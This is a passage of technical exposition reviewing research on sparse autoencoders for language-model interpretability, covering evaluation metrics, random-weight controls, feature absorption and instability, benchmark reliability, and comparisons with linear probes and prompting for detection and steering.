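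Here $L_{\text{original}}$ is the model's normal prediction error, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ its error with the reconstruction and $L_{\text{zero}}$ its error with every activation set to zero. Zeroing the residual stream ruins a model's predictions, so almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. If the three errors were 2, 2.4 and 12, the loss recovered would be 96 per cent, even though an increase from 2 to 2.4 is large for a language model. GPT-4's autoencoder scored 98.2 per cent. Bricken and colleagues had reported 79 per cent for their main dictionary and 94.5 per cent for one of the largest, and had warned that this measure probably overstates how much the latents explain.

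Gao and colleagues also concede that many randomly chosen activations of their latents, especially in GPT-4, don't yet fit a single clear concept. They hope better techniques and larger dictionaries will fix this.

Outside researchers can't run these experiments on Claude or GPT-4 because the companies don't release the models' weights. OpenAI did publish autoencoders for GPT-2 small, a much older model. In July, Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of sparse autoencoders for two of its open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which have roughly 2 billion and 9 billion weights.

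The larger successor, Gemma Scope 2, came out in 2025. It covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion weights, with JumpReLU autoencoders and transcoders, related tools that predict a layer's output from its input (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). Google DeepMind's release announcement, also titled *Gemma Scope 2*, says the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. In a separate post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team added that the collection includes versions adapted to chat models, which makes it possible to study behaviour such as refusing a request.

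## Sparse autoencoders tested on random networks and random directions

A language model can write an accurate label for a latent even when the autoencoder was trained on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by adapting the test that Adebayo and colleagues had used on saliency maps. They randomised a language model's weights, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations and scored the latents in the usual way. Researchers train a new autoencoder for each network, so the latents, unlike some saliency maps, can't be independent of the weights. If the scores stay high after randomisation, the scoring method may therefore be at fault.

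### Dictionaries for untrained language models

Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. In one version of each model, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input and output. They also used the copies that Pythia's developers had saved before training began. As a negative control, they ran the trained model with random noise in place of each token's vector, so a repeated token got a different vector each time.

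They trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active latents on several layers of each version and drew 100 latents at random from each dictionary. A large Llama model wrote a label for each latent. In a test called fuzzing, the model was then given passages with some tokens marked and had to judge from the label whether the marked tokens activate the latent. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

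For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The randomised versions were also generally closer to the trained model than to the control on explained variance. This comparison doesn't work for loss recovered, because a random network predicts text badly with or without the autoencoder. Small models were an exception. The randomised 70-million-weight model scored relatively low, which fits the finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

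The latents themselves did differ between the trained and randomised models. A random network still gives each token a characteristic vector, so an autoencoder can learn a very easily labelled latent that responds to one word. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, with 0 meaning that all the activation falls on one token. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the randomised models. The fuzzing score doesn't measure this difference, because the labels "the word 'Paris'" and "sarcasm" can both get full marks.

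A little algebra shows why random weights need not destroy the structure that an autoencoder looks for. Suppose a vector $x$ is a sum of a few feature directions, the columns of a matrix $D$, with strengths $z$. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$x = Dz \quad\Rightarrow\quad Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions change, but the short list of active features stays the same. In small experiments, random networks even seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues don't know whether the sparsity in random language models comes mainly from the text or from the network. They claim only that a high average score is no evidence that autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones, not that autoencoders find nothing more.

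### Artificial data with known features

Nobody knows which features an autoencoder should find in a real language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* with artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each vector by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, to match the data. For each true direction, they computed the cosine similarity to the closest latent, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

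When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK (a variant that shares out the active latents over a batch of tokens) recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a similarity above 0.8 to any latent. Yet these three architectures explained about 67 per cent of the variance, which many researchers would consider respectable.

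In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four architectures explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common. The frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used imply that the most common 7 to 9 per cent of features account for 50 to 60 per cent of all activity, so an autoencoder can explain much of the variance without finding the rarer ones.

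The test may be harsher than real conditions because its features interfere with each other more. With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, the interference on any one feature is typically about $\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45$ of a normal signal. With 160 active in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, it would be about 0.26. But TopK's near-perfect result with equally common features shows that this interference doesn't make recovery impossible. The test may be easier in another respect, because its features were independent of each other, unlike concepts in real text. Korznikov and colleagues expect correlations to make the task harder.

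### Dictionaries with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an autoencoder does when it can't learn one of its parts. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B and 131,072 on Llama 3 8B, along with three controls:

- With a frozen decoder, the dictionary directions $d_i$ are random and never change. Training can only adjust when each latent is active and how strongly.
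- With a frozen encoder, the detecting directions $e_i$ are random and never change. Training can adjust each latent's threshold and what it writes back into the vector.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the dictionary directions start out random and may move, as long as their cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above. The encoder learns freely.

The researchers then ran the usual tests. For interpretability, GPT-4o mini wrote a label for each of 200 latents and used it to predict which of 100 passages activate the latent. For probing, they picked the latent that best separates two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and measured how well a simple classifier does with that latent alone. For editing, they took a sentence about Paris, replaced some of the latents' values with their values for Tokyo, and checked whether the model placed Paris in Japan while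 still saying that people there speak French.

The abstract reports that the controls "match" fully trained autoencoders, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But these scores don't all belong to the same control. For a BatchTopK autoencoder in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
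|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for editing from the soft-frozen one. No single control nearly matches full training on every measure. Across both models and all the repeated settings, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing.

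The soft-frozen decoder is also a weak null, because it can learn a good deal. A similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. If $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1, the rule permits

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

Training chooses $u$, so a latent can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any concept. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature having a similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction is below $10^{-315}$, and infer that these latents can't line up with the true features. Their calculation rules out a close match, but it doesn't rule out a similarity of 0.6, which is far higher than the 0.02 or so that is typical of two random directions in Gemma's space.

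Their own figures show that a little movement helps. Random directions that never move reach an explained variance of 0.43 and an editing score of 0.56. Letting them turn by up to 18 degrees, the limit set by a required similarity of 0.95, raises these to 0.69 and 0.68. (The frozen decoder in the table does better on explained variance because its random directions follow the spread of the model's real activations.) Movement doesn't improve probing with one latent, so this objection doesn't affect the probing result.

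Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. With a frozen decoder, the encoder is still fully trained, so good scores on these two tests tell us little about random directions. Freezing the encoder is the stricter control. The frozen-encoder version has a probing score of 0.64, which is 0.14 above guessing, while the fully trained version scores 0.22 above guessing. About 30 per cent of the frozen-encoder latents had interpretability scores above 0.7. With tens of thousands of random detectors, some will respond to reviews or French text by chance, and the probing test then selects the best of these.

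So the controls show that impressive-sounding scores, such as 0.69 for probing, are meaningless without a comparison, but they don't show that trained autoencoders are no better than random ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of current evaluation rather than a judgment of the method, much as Adebayo and colleagues had done with saliency maps.

### How a latent for "pet" can miss dogs

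Even a well-trained dictionary may not divide concepts as a person would. In splitting, which Bricken and colleagues saw with base64, several narrower latents replace one general latent. In a related effect called absorption, the general latent remains but fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover, because a narrower latent covers them instead.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a model represents "pet" and "dog" by perpendicular directions $a_p$ and $a_d$ of length 1, and a text about a dog produces the vector $a_p + a_d$. An autoencoder with a latent for each concept can rebuild the vector in the obvious way, but one with a combined direction can do it with a single latent:

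$$a_p + a_d \;=\; 1\cdot a_p + 1\cdot a_d \;=\; \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{a_p + a_d}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both are exact, but the activations add up to 2 in the first case and about 1.41 in the second, so training favours the combined latent. The "pet" latent then stays at zero for dogs and may respond only to rabbits and hamsters. Its strongest examples would still suggest the label "pets", but anyone using it to find texts about pets would miss all those about dogs.

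In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) report measurements for an example based on the first letters of words. They trained dictionaries of different sizes on an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. The table shows how often some latents were active on words with a given beginning.

| Dictionary size | Latent | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
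|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | general "a" | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | general "a" | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | "ab" | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 | "ap" | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| 2,048 | "as" | 3% | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| 131,072 | general "a" | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary of 2,048 latents, the general latent misses most words that begin with "ab", "ap" or "as", and each of these prefixes has its own latent. The direction of the "ab" latent contains a good part of the "a" direction, as the calculation predicts. The largest dictionary again has the general latent, along with separate latents for the narrower groups.

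Dictionary size may not be the cause, though. The largest dictionary could use 128 latents per text, and the smaller ones only 32. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use 128 as well, the dip disappeared. They suspect that splitting results mainly from too strict a limit on active latents. That would make it a problem with the settings rather than with dictionaries in general.

### Features that survive in larger dictionaries

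Peng and colleagues use this case in a broader defence of sparse autoencoders. They assume that a model's vectors are sums of a few "atomic" features from a very long list. From this they prove that a dictionary much shorter than the list still recovers the most common atoms, and that larger dictionaries recover more of them. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs in which atom $i$ is active, the theorem guarantees that a dictionary of size $m$ recovers the atom whenever

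$$p_i \;\ge\; C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where the atoms run from most to least common and $C$ is a constant. The sum on the right covers everything the dictionary has no room for. If the frequencies fall off as $1/i^2$, the sum is roughly proportional to $1/m$, so the guarantee covers atoms up to about $\sqrt{m/C}$. A dictionary four times as large then guarantees only twice as many atoms, although Peng and colleagues recovered many more in simulations.

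They explain the result with an invented word, "sidewalktree", which someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might use to save space. But to describe a tree on its own, that person would need a second word meaning "no sidewalk", so separate words for trees and pavements soon take less space.

The theory predicts that many latents of a small dictionary should reappear in all larger ones. Peng and colleagues tested this with dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, one from Google's Gemini family and one based on Llama. About 70 per cent of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger dictionary. When they compared activations instead of directions, the figures were 60 and 66 per cent. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. For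 principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which data vary most, the figure never exceeded 15 per cent.

This is good evidence against the view that larger dictionaries just split the same concepts into smaller pieces. But Peng and colleagues tested embeddings of whole texts and left the residual stream of a language model, which most of the disputed results concern, to later work. Agreement between dictionaries also doesn't prove that the model's later layers use the shared features.

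The theorem also assumes that training comes close to the best possible dictionary of a given size. Korznikov and colleagues' experiment on artificial data shows that it may not. The data contained 3,200 equally common features, and the autoencoders had 3,200 latents, enough to represent each feature separately. Three of the four architectures still left a third of the variance unexplained and recovered almost none of the features.

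### What changes when training starts again

Two dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same model and data, can also differ, because training starts from random directions that depend on the seed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports that Paulo and Belrose (2025) found only about 30 per cent of features were shared between runs with different seeds. If a latent for deception appears in one run and not in the next, it is hard to argue that the autoencoder discovered a part of the model that was already there.

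Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at the latents that fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, changing only the seed. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of runs. Roughly 52 per cent of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95 per cent of runs), and 10 per cent were unstable (reappearing in 5 per cent or fewer).

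These figures look much better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the studies aren't directly comparable because Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to agree, a stricter test. The architecture also affects stability. Older autoencoders, which penalise the sum of activations, had almost no unstable latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, but they explained less of the variance than TopK autoencoders did at a similar sparsity.

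The unstable latents were mostly minor. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and 39 per cent of their labels mentioned word fragments, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents. Removing a set of stable latents worsened the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

The unstable latents weren't pure noise either. Suppose a model varies freely within a plane. One run might describe the plane with arrows pointing north and east, and another with arrows pointing north-east and south-east. None of the arrows match, but both pairs span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, where the unstable latents of one run occupied nearly the same region of the space as those of another. They then built artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The ordinary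 features returned in nearly every run, while those in the plane returned only about a quarter of the time. A shared plane is therefore enough to cause the instability, but it may not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

A reproducible region is less useful than a reproducible direction for monitoring a single latent. More training helps, but about 8 per cent of latents in the main GPT-2 experiment were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

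Stability clearly separates a trained network from an untrained one, which the interpretability scores failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although automatic labels for the random model could still score highly. Few other measures separate the two so clearly, but counting how often a latent returns takes a lot of compute because it requires training several dictionaries.

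Reconstruction is a poor substitute for that check. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. The smaller runs preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the largest. But only 2 per cent of the latents trained on 5 million tokens had a close match in the 500-million-token dictionary, rising to 17 per cent at 25 million and 29 per cent at 50 million. Weaker matches could be meaningless. In an example from another kind of autoencoder, a latent for words about cancer and medical research was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code. Two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same index number in both dictionaries, so the runs probably started from the same random directions, and runs with different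 seeds might agree less.

### Faulty dictionaries or faulty benchmarks

Most of these experiments rely on tests from SAEBench, the standard collection for comparing sparse autoencoders. If a test is unreliable, a random control's good score may reflect a flaw in the test more than the quality of the dictionary. Chanin checked how noisy six of the tests are, whether their scores improve as training proceeds, and, where possible, whether they agree with the ground truth on artificial data.

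Two of the tests failed badly. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two attributes, such as a person's profession and gender. It then removes the latents most closely tied to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents tied to one profession and checks that classifiers for other professions still work. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as the autoencoders trained, as if training made them worse. Chanin also built a perfect dictionary for artificial data, and SCR at its standard setting ranked it below 11 of 35 trained ones.

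Probing did better, in that its scores on artificial data mostly rose with the share of true structure that a dictionary had captured. But when Chanin reran the one-latent version five times on the same dictionary, the scores varied so much that two single runs would have to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be more than noise. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 in Korznikov and colleagues' abstract is smaller than that, although they averaged over three training runs. A newer version of the test, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, needs a difference of only 0.004.

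The most informative part of the audit for the random controls compares three versions of one Gemma Scope dictionary. The first is intact. In the second, Chanin shuffled the decoder, so each latent is active at the right times but writes the wrong direction into the vector. In the third, both the encoder and the decoder are random, and a threshold keeps the usual number of latents active.

| Test | Intact | Shuffled decoder | Fully random |
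|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five latents | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Probing, 113 datasets | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Editing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| SCR | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TPP | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Probing and auto-interpretability can't detect a scrambled decoder, so a dictionary could score very well on both tests even if its directions were useless for steering. This also confirms that the frozen-decoder results on those tests provide little evidence about whether the learned directions matter. The editing test does depend on the directions, and it separates the intact dictionary from both damaged ones by a wide margin.

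Trained autoencoders beat the fully random dictionary, a control that has learned nothing, on all six tests. On probing and auto-interpretability, however, the random dictionary scored well enough that someone without the comparison might take it for a weak but meaningful dictionary. Small differences between trained dictionaries are even harder to measure. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each. On several tests, a different variant scored best with each seed, so researchers who choose designs by these scores may be responding to chance differences.

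Better tests would not remove the whole problem, because some evidence against the dictionaries doesn't depend on SAEBench. Korznikov and colleagues compared the latents directly with the features they had put into the data, and most of the features were missing. Chanin's artificial data, which include hierarchies and correlations, gave milder results. The trained dictionaries matched the true directions with an average similarity between 0.56 and 0.79, where 1 is perfect. Yet nearly all of these dictionaries scored above 0.99 when probed with 16 latents for single features they had room to learn.

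## Sparse autoencoders against simple classifiers and prompts

A dictionary with missing or unstable latents might still be good enough for practical work. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had built Gemma Scope, tested this by using its sparse autoencoders for a task that a much simpler method can also do. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described the results in an online post in March 2025. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders will ever help with hard problems such as detecting deception, they should already make some useful task easier.

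### Harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B

The task was to tell from the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B whether a user was asking for something harmful. A request counted as harmful because of what the user wanted, whether or not the model refused. The comparison method was a dense linear probe, which has a weight for every number in the activation vector $x$. The rival was a sparse probe, which sees only the activations of $k$ chosen latents:

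$$\text{dense: } w \cdot x + c \qquad\qquad \text{sparse: } \sum_{i \in S} v_i\, f_i(x) + c, \quad |S| = k$$

Smith and colleagues expected the dense probe to do better on requests like those in its training data, and the sparse probe to do better on unfamiliar ones. If the harmful requests in the training data happen to be a little more formal than the harmless ones, a dense probe can pick up on that and many similar quirks. A probe with only five latents, for things like danger and violence, can pick up few of them, so it should be less affected when they disappear.

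They trained the probes on 4,046 requests and checked them on 1,014 more of the same kind. The main test used a shifted set of 3,850 requests from other collections, which included new ways of disguising harmful requests and of making harmless ones look suspicious. The team measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

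The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation requests and 0.999 on the shifted set. No single latent could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on the validation requests, but they were distinctly worse on the shifted set, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

One possible reason was that the autoencoders had been trained on ordinary text, which included none of the model's replies in conversations. The team trained them further on chat data, which closed about half the gap to the dense probe. Training new autoencoders from scratch on chat data worked about equally well.

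### What the reconstruction leaves out

A sparse probe could fail because the dictionary lacks the necessary information, or because a short list of latents can't express it. To separate the two, Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary dense probe on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, which draws on the whole dictionary. If $e$ is the reconstruction error, then for any probe direction $w$

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot e$$

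If the error had nothing to do with harmful intent, a probe on $\hat{x}$ should do as well as one on $x$. On familiar requests, the probe on $\hat{x}$ scored less than 0.003 lower. On the shifted set, it scored 0.048 lower with the original autoencoder and 0.039 lower with the one trained further on chat data. A drop from 0.999 to about 0.95 means ranking roughly one pair in 20 incorrectly instead of one in 1,000.

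The autoencoder had therefore kept enough information to classify familiar requests but lost some of the information that helps classify unfamiliar ones. Explained variance can't reveal this loss because it measures only the size of the error.

Lost information is probably only part of the explanation. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the dictionary may have learned those concepts badly. The dictionary may also represent misleading cues as cleanly as real ones, in which case limiting a probe to a few latents would not stop it from relying on those cues. Smith and colleagues ended up unsure whether even a perfect dictionary should beat a dense probe on this task.

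The comparison was also slightly unfair to the sparse autoencoders. One of the latents that best separated an early version of the data responded to question marks, because only the harmless requests contained questions. The team removed this and similar formatting differences before the final test. Otherwise, the dense probe might have learned to rely on them too and done worse on the shifted set.

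### What Google DeepMind stopped prioritising

The team gave lower priority to understanding and improving sparse autoencoders themselves. It still planned other interpretability work, which included comparing different versions of a model, studying models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive, and interpreting models that reason at length before they answer. It also kept sparse autoencoders as one tool among several, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 later in 2025.

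Smith and colleagues write that the probing result alone would not have made them change direction. They were worried because other groups had found similar failures, while the clear successes mostly involved narrow tasks with simple concepts. They thought the field had probably invested too much in sparse autoencoders.

Hendrycks and Hiscott count the decision among the failures of mechanistic interpretability. However, the linear probes that outperformed sparse autoencoders also use the model's internal activations. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well the probes worked and recommend them for monitoring advanced models for unsafe behaviour because they take little computation. A probe that detects a pattern across a whole layer is close to the representation engineering that Hendrycks prefers, so the result supports his choice of method more than his doubts about studying models'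 internals.

### Four kinds of difficult data

Measuring how often sparse autoencoders help requires many tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on those. They compared it with five standard methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression, the usual kind of linear probe. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent.

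Someone who tries many autoencoders and reports the one with the best test score will make the method look better than it is. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by imitating a user who has to choose a method before seeing the test data. Let $M$ be the set of standard methods and $M^+$ the same set with the sparse probes added. The user picks the method with the best validation score from each set, and the benefit of having sparse autoencoders is the difference in test scores:

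$$m^*(M) = \arg\max_{m \in M} \text{AUC}_{\text{val}}(m), \qquad \text{gain} = \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(m^*(M^+)\big) - \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(m^*(M)\big)$$

The gain can be negative. If a sparse probe scores 0.91 on the validation data and the best alternative scores 0.90, the user will choose the sparse probe. If the sparse probe then scores 0.87 on the test data and the alternative would have scored 0.89, having the sparse probe available has lowered the test score by 0.02.

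With plenty of balanced data, the user would have chosen a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. This was expected, because dense probes already work well when data are plentiful. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore made the tasks harder in four ways. They cut the number of training examples to as few as two, made one class much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half of the training labels. For eight tasks, they also changed the test data, for instance by translating the text.

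Sparse probes gave no meaningful average improvement with scarce or unbalanced data, although the user sometimes chose them for as many as 40 tasks. Validation data predict test performance poorly when labels are flipped or the test data are changed, so the researchers compared a sparse probe directly with logistic regression in these cases. The sparse probe did no better with flipped labels and often did worse on changed data.

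One of the failures has a clear cause. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single latent scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on text translated into French. The researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent responded most to English and not at all to French. As with absorption, the latent detects less than its automatic label, "mentions of living rooms", suggests.

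### Gains that disappeared

Some results at first favoured sparse autoencoders. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage on a biology task when they recorded each latent's strongest activation anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues had looked only at the last token, and their sparse probes beat the standard methods on 2.2 per cent of tasks. When they used the strongest activation instead, this rose to 19.6 per cent.

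But the sparse probes could now draw on the whole text, while their rivals still saw one token. The researchers therefore trained a standard probe that also reads every token. It learns one direction $q$ for deciding which tokens matter and another, $v$, for detecting the property:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\, (x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$, and the weights $a_t$ add up to 1. The share of tasks on which sparse probes did better fell to 8.7 per cent when they were compared with this baseline.

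Similarly, latents exposed faults in the data. One latent for ungrammatical text disagreed with many labels in a well-known collection of sentences, and the disputed sentences often turned out to be ungrammatical. Logistic regression later found the same errors, but the latent was better at classifying the mislabelled sentences, and existing collections of labelled latents made such problems easier to spot.

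Kantamneni and colleagues ran every probe in their main experiments on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B because the standard methods did best there, which may bias the comparison towards those methods. A concept might fit into a few latents at some other layer, whereas a dense probe can make up for a poor choice of layer by combining many weak signals. The researchers also concede that even a model's true features might give a classifier only a small advantage. Their results are therefore better evidence about how useful the dictionaries are for classification than about whether the latents are the model's true features.

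### Detection and steering in AxBench

The Golden Gate Bridge experiment made steering the best-known use of sparse autoencoders, but Templeton and colleagues did not compare it with asking the model to talk about the bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting. It used the labels of 500 Gemma Scope latents at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B as concepts to detect and steer towards. A language model wrote texts that contained each concept, and each supervised method was trained on 144 examples per concept.

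The simplest supervised method, difference in means, subtracts the average activation vector of the texts without the concept from that of the texts with it:

$$w = \frac{1}{|X^+|}\sum_{x \in X^+} x \;-\; \frac{1}{|X^-|}\sum_{x \in X^-} x$$

Computing $w \cdot x$ detects the concept, and adding a multiple of $w$ to the activations steers the model. A language model wrote the prompt, an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request.

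Another language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept ($C$), followed the user's instruction ($I$) and was fluent ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single zero makes the score zero. A model that mentions the bridge in every sentence and ignores the question therefore scores zero. The table shows averages over both models and both layers.

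| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen with the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
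| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The prompt steered better than the latent on about 95 per cent of concepts, and difference in means did so on about 59 per cent.

Most of the autoencoders' deficit on detection came from the labels. When Wu and colleagues used the 144 examples to pick the latent that best detected the concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionaries often contained a good detector, but choosing latents by their automatic labels missed it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the poor results partly reflect the labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. The detection test also seems fairly easy, since counting words works almost as well as the latent chosen using the examples.

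Better detection did nothing for steering. The linear probe is an even clearer case, because it was among the best detectors and steered worse than the latents. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a concept of strength $c$ affects only the first of two numbers, while unrelated noise $n$ affects both:

$$x = (c + n,\; n)$$

The best detector subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the noise and leaves $c$, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. But adding that direction to $x$ also changes the second number, which the concept does not affect. The right direction for steering is $(1, 0)$, and the difference in means approaches it as the number of examples grows. A sparse autoencoder has separate directions for detecting and writing, so it could in principle get both right.

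### Choosing latents by their effects

If detection is a poor guide, one can choose latents by what they do to the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, first list the 20 tokens that a latent's dictionary direction most directly promotes. They then amplify the latent on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and see whether those tokens become likely. If the highest-ranked of them has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the output score is the change in

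$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

One latent in Gemma 2 was active on the word "primary" and had an output score near zero. When the researchers turned it up, the model eventually kept repeating "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another latent, which promotes the word "hair", had an output score of 0.81, and turning it up produced a readable sentence about a girl with messy hair. Few latents both respond to a word and promote it. Latents in early layers mostly respond to the input, and latents in late layers mostly affect the output.

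Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the steering score for Gemma 2 9B to 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe this as roughly a threefold improvement, because they compare it with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported. But when Arad and colleagues repeated the original test without the filter, they got 0.293 and 0.387. Compared with those results, the filter improved the score by 86 per cent at layer 20 and 21 per cent at layer 31.

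The filtered scores also cover only the concepts whose latents pass the test, while the other methods were scored on all 500. Even with this advantage, the latents beat ReFT-r1 only at the later layer (0.470 against 0.401), and prompts scored above 1 at both layers. Filtering is useful for someone who can choose among latents, but it doesn't help someone who needs a specific concept whose latent fails the test.

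### Do readable latents steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models and compared each one's average auto-interpretability score with its average steering score. They used Kendall's rank coefficient $\tau$, which counts how often two rankings put a pair in the same order. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is

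$$\frac{1 + \tau}{2}$$

The rank correlation between an autoencoder's readability and its usefulness for steering was 0.298, so in about 65 per cent of pairs the more readable autoencoder was also better for steering. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest autoencoders and disappeared in those with many active latents.

Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the probability of the model's most likely next token. Average steering scores rose from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B. They report an average improvement of 52.52 per cent over selection by output score, though the averages for the three models suggest gains of 13 to 41 per cent. They also tried several groups of latents for each autoencoder and kept the group that steered best, which probably inflates the result.

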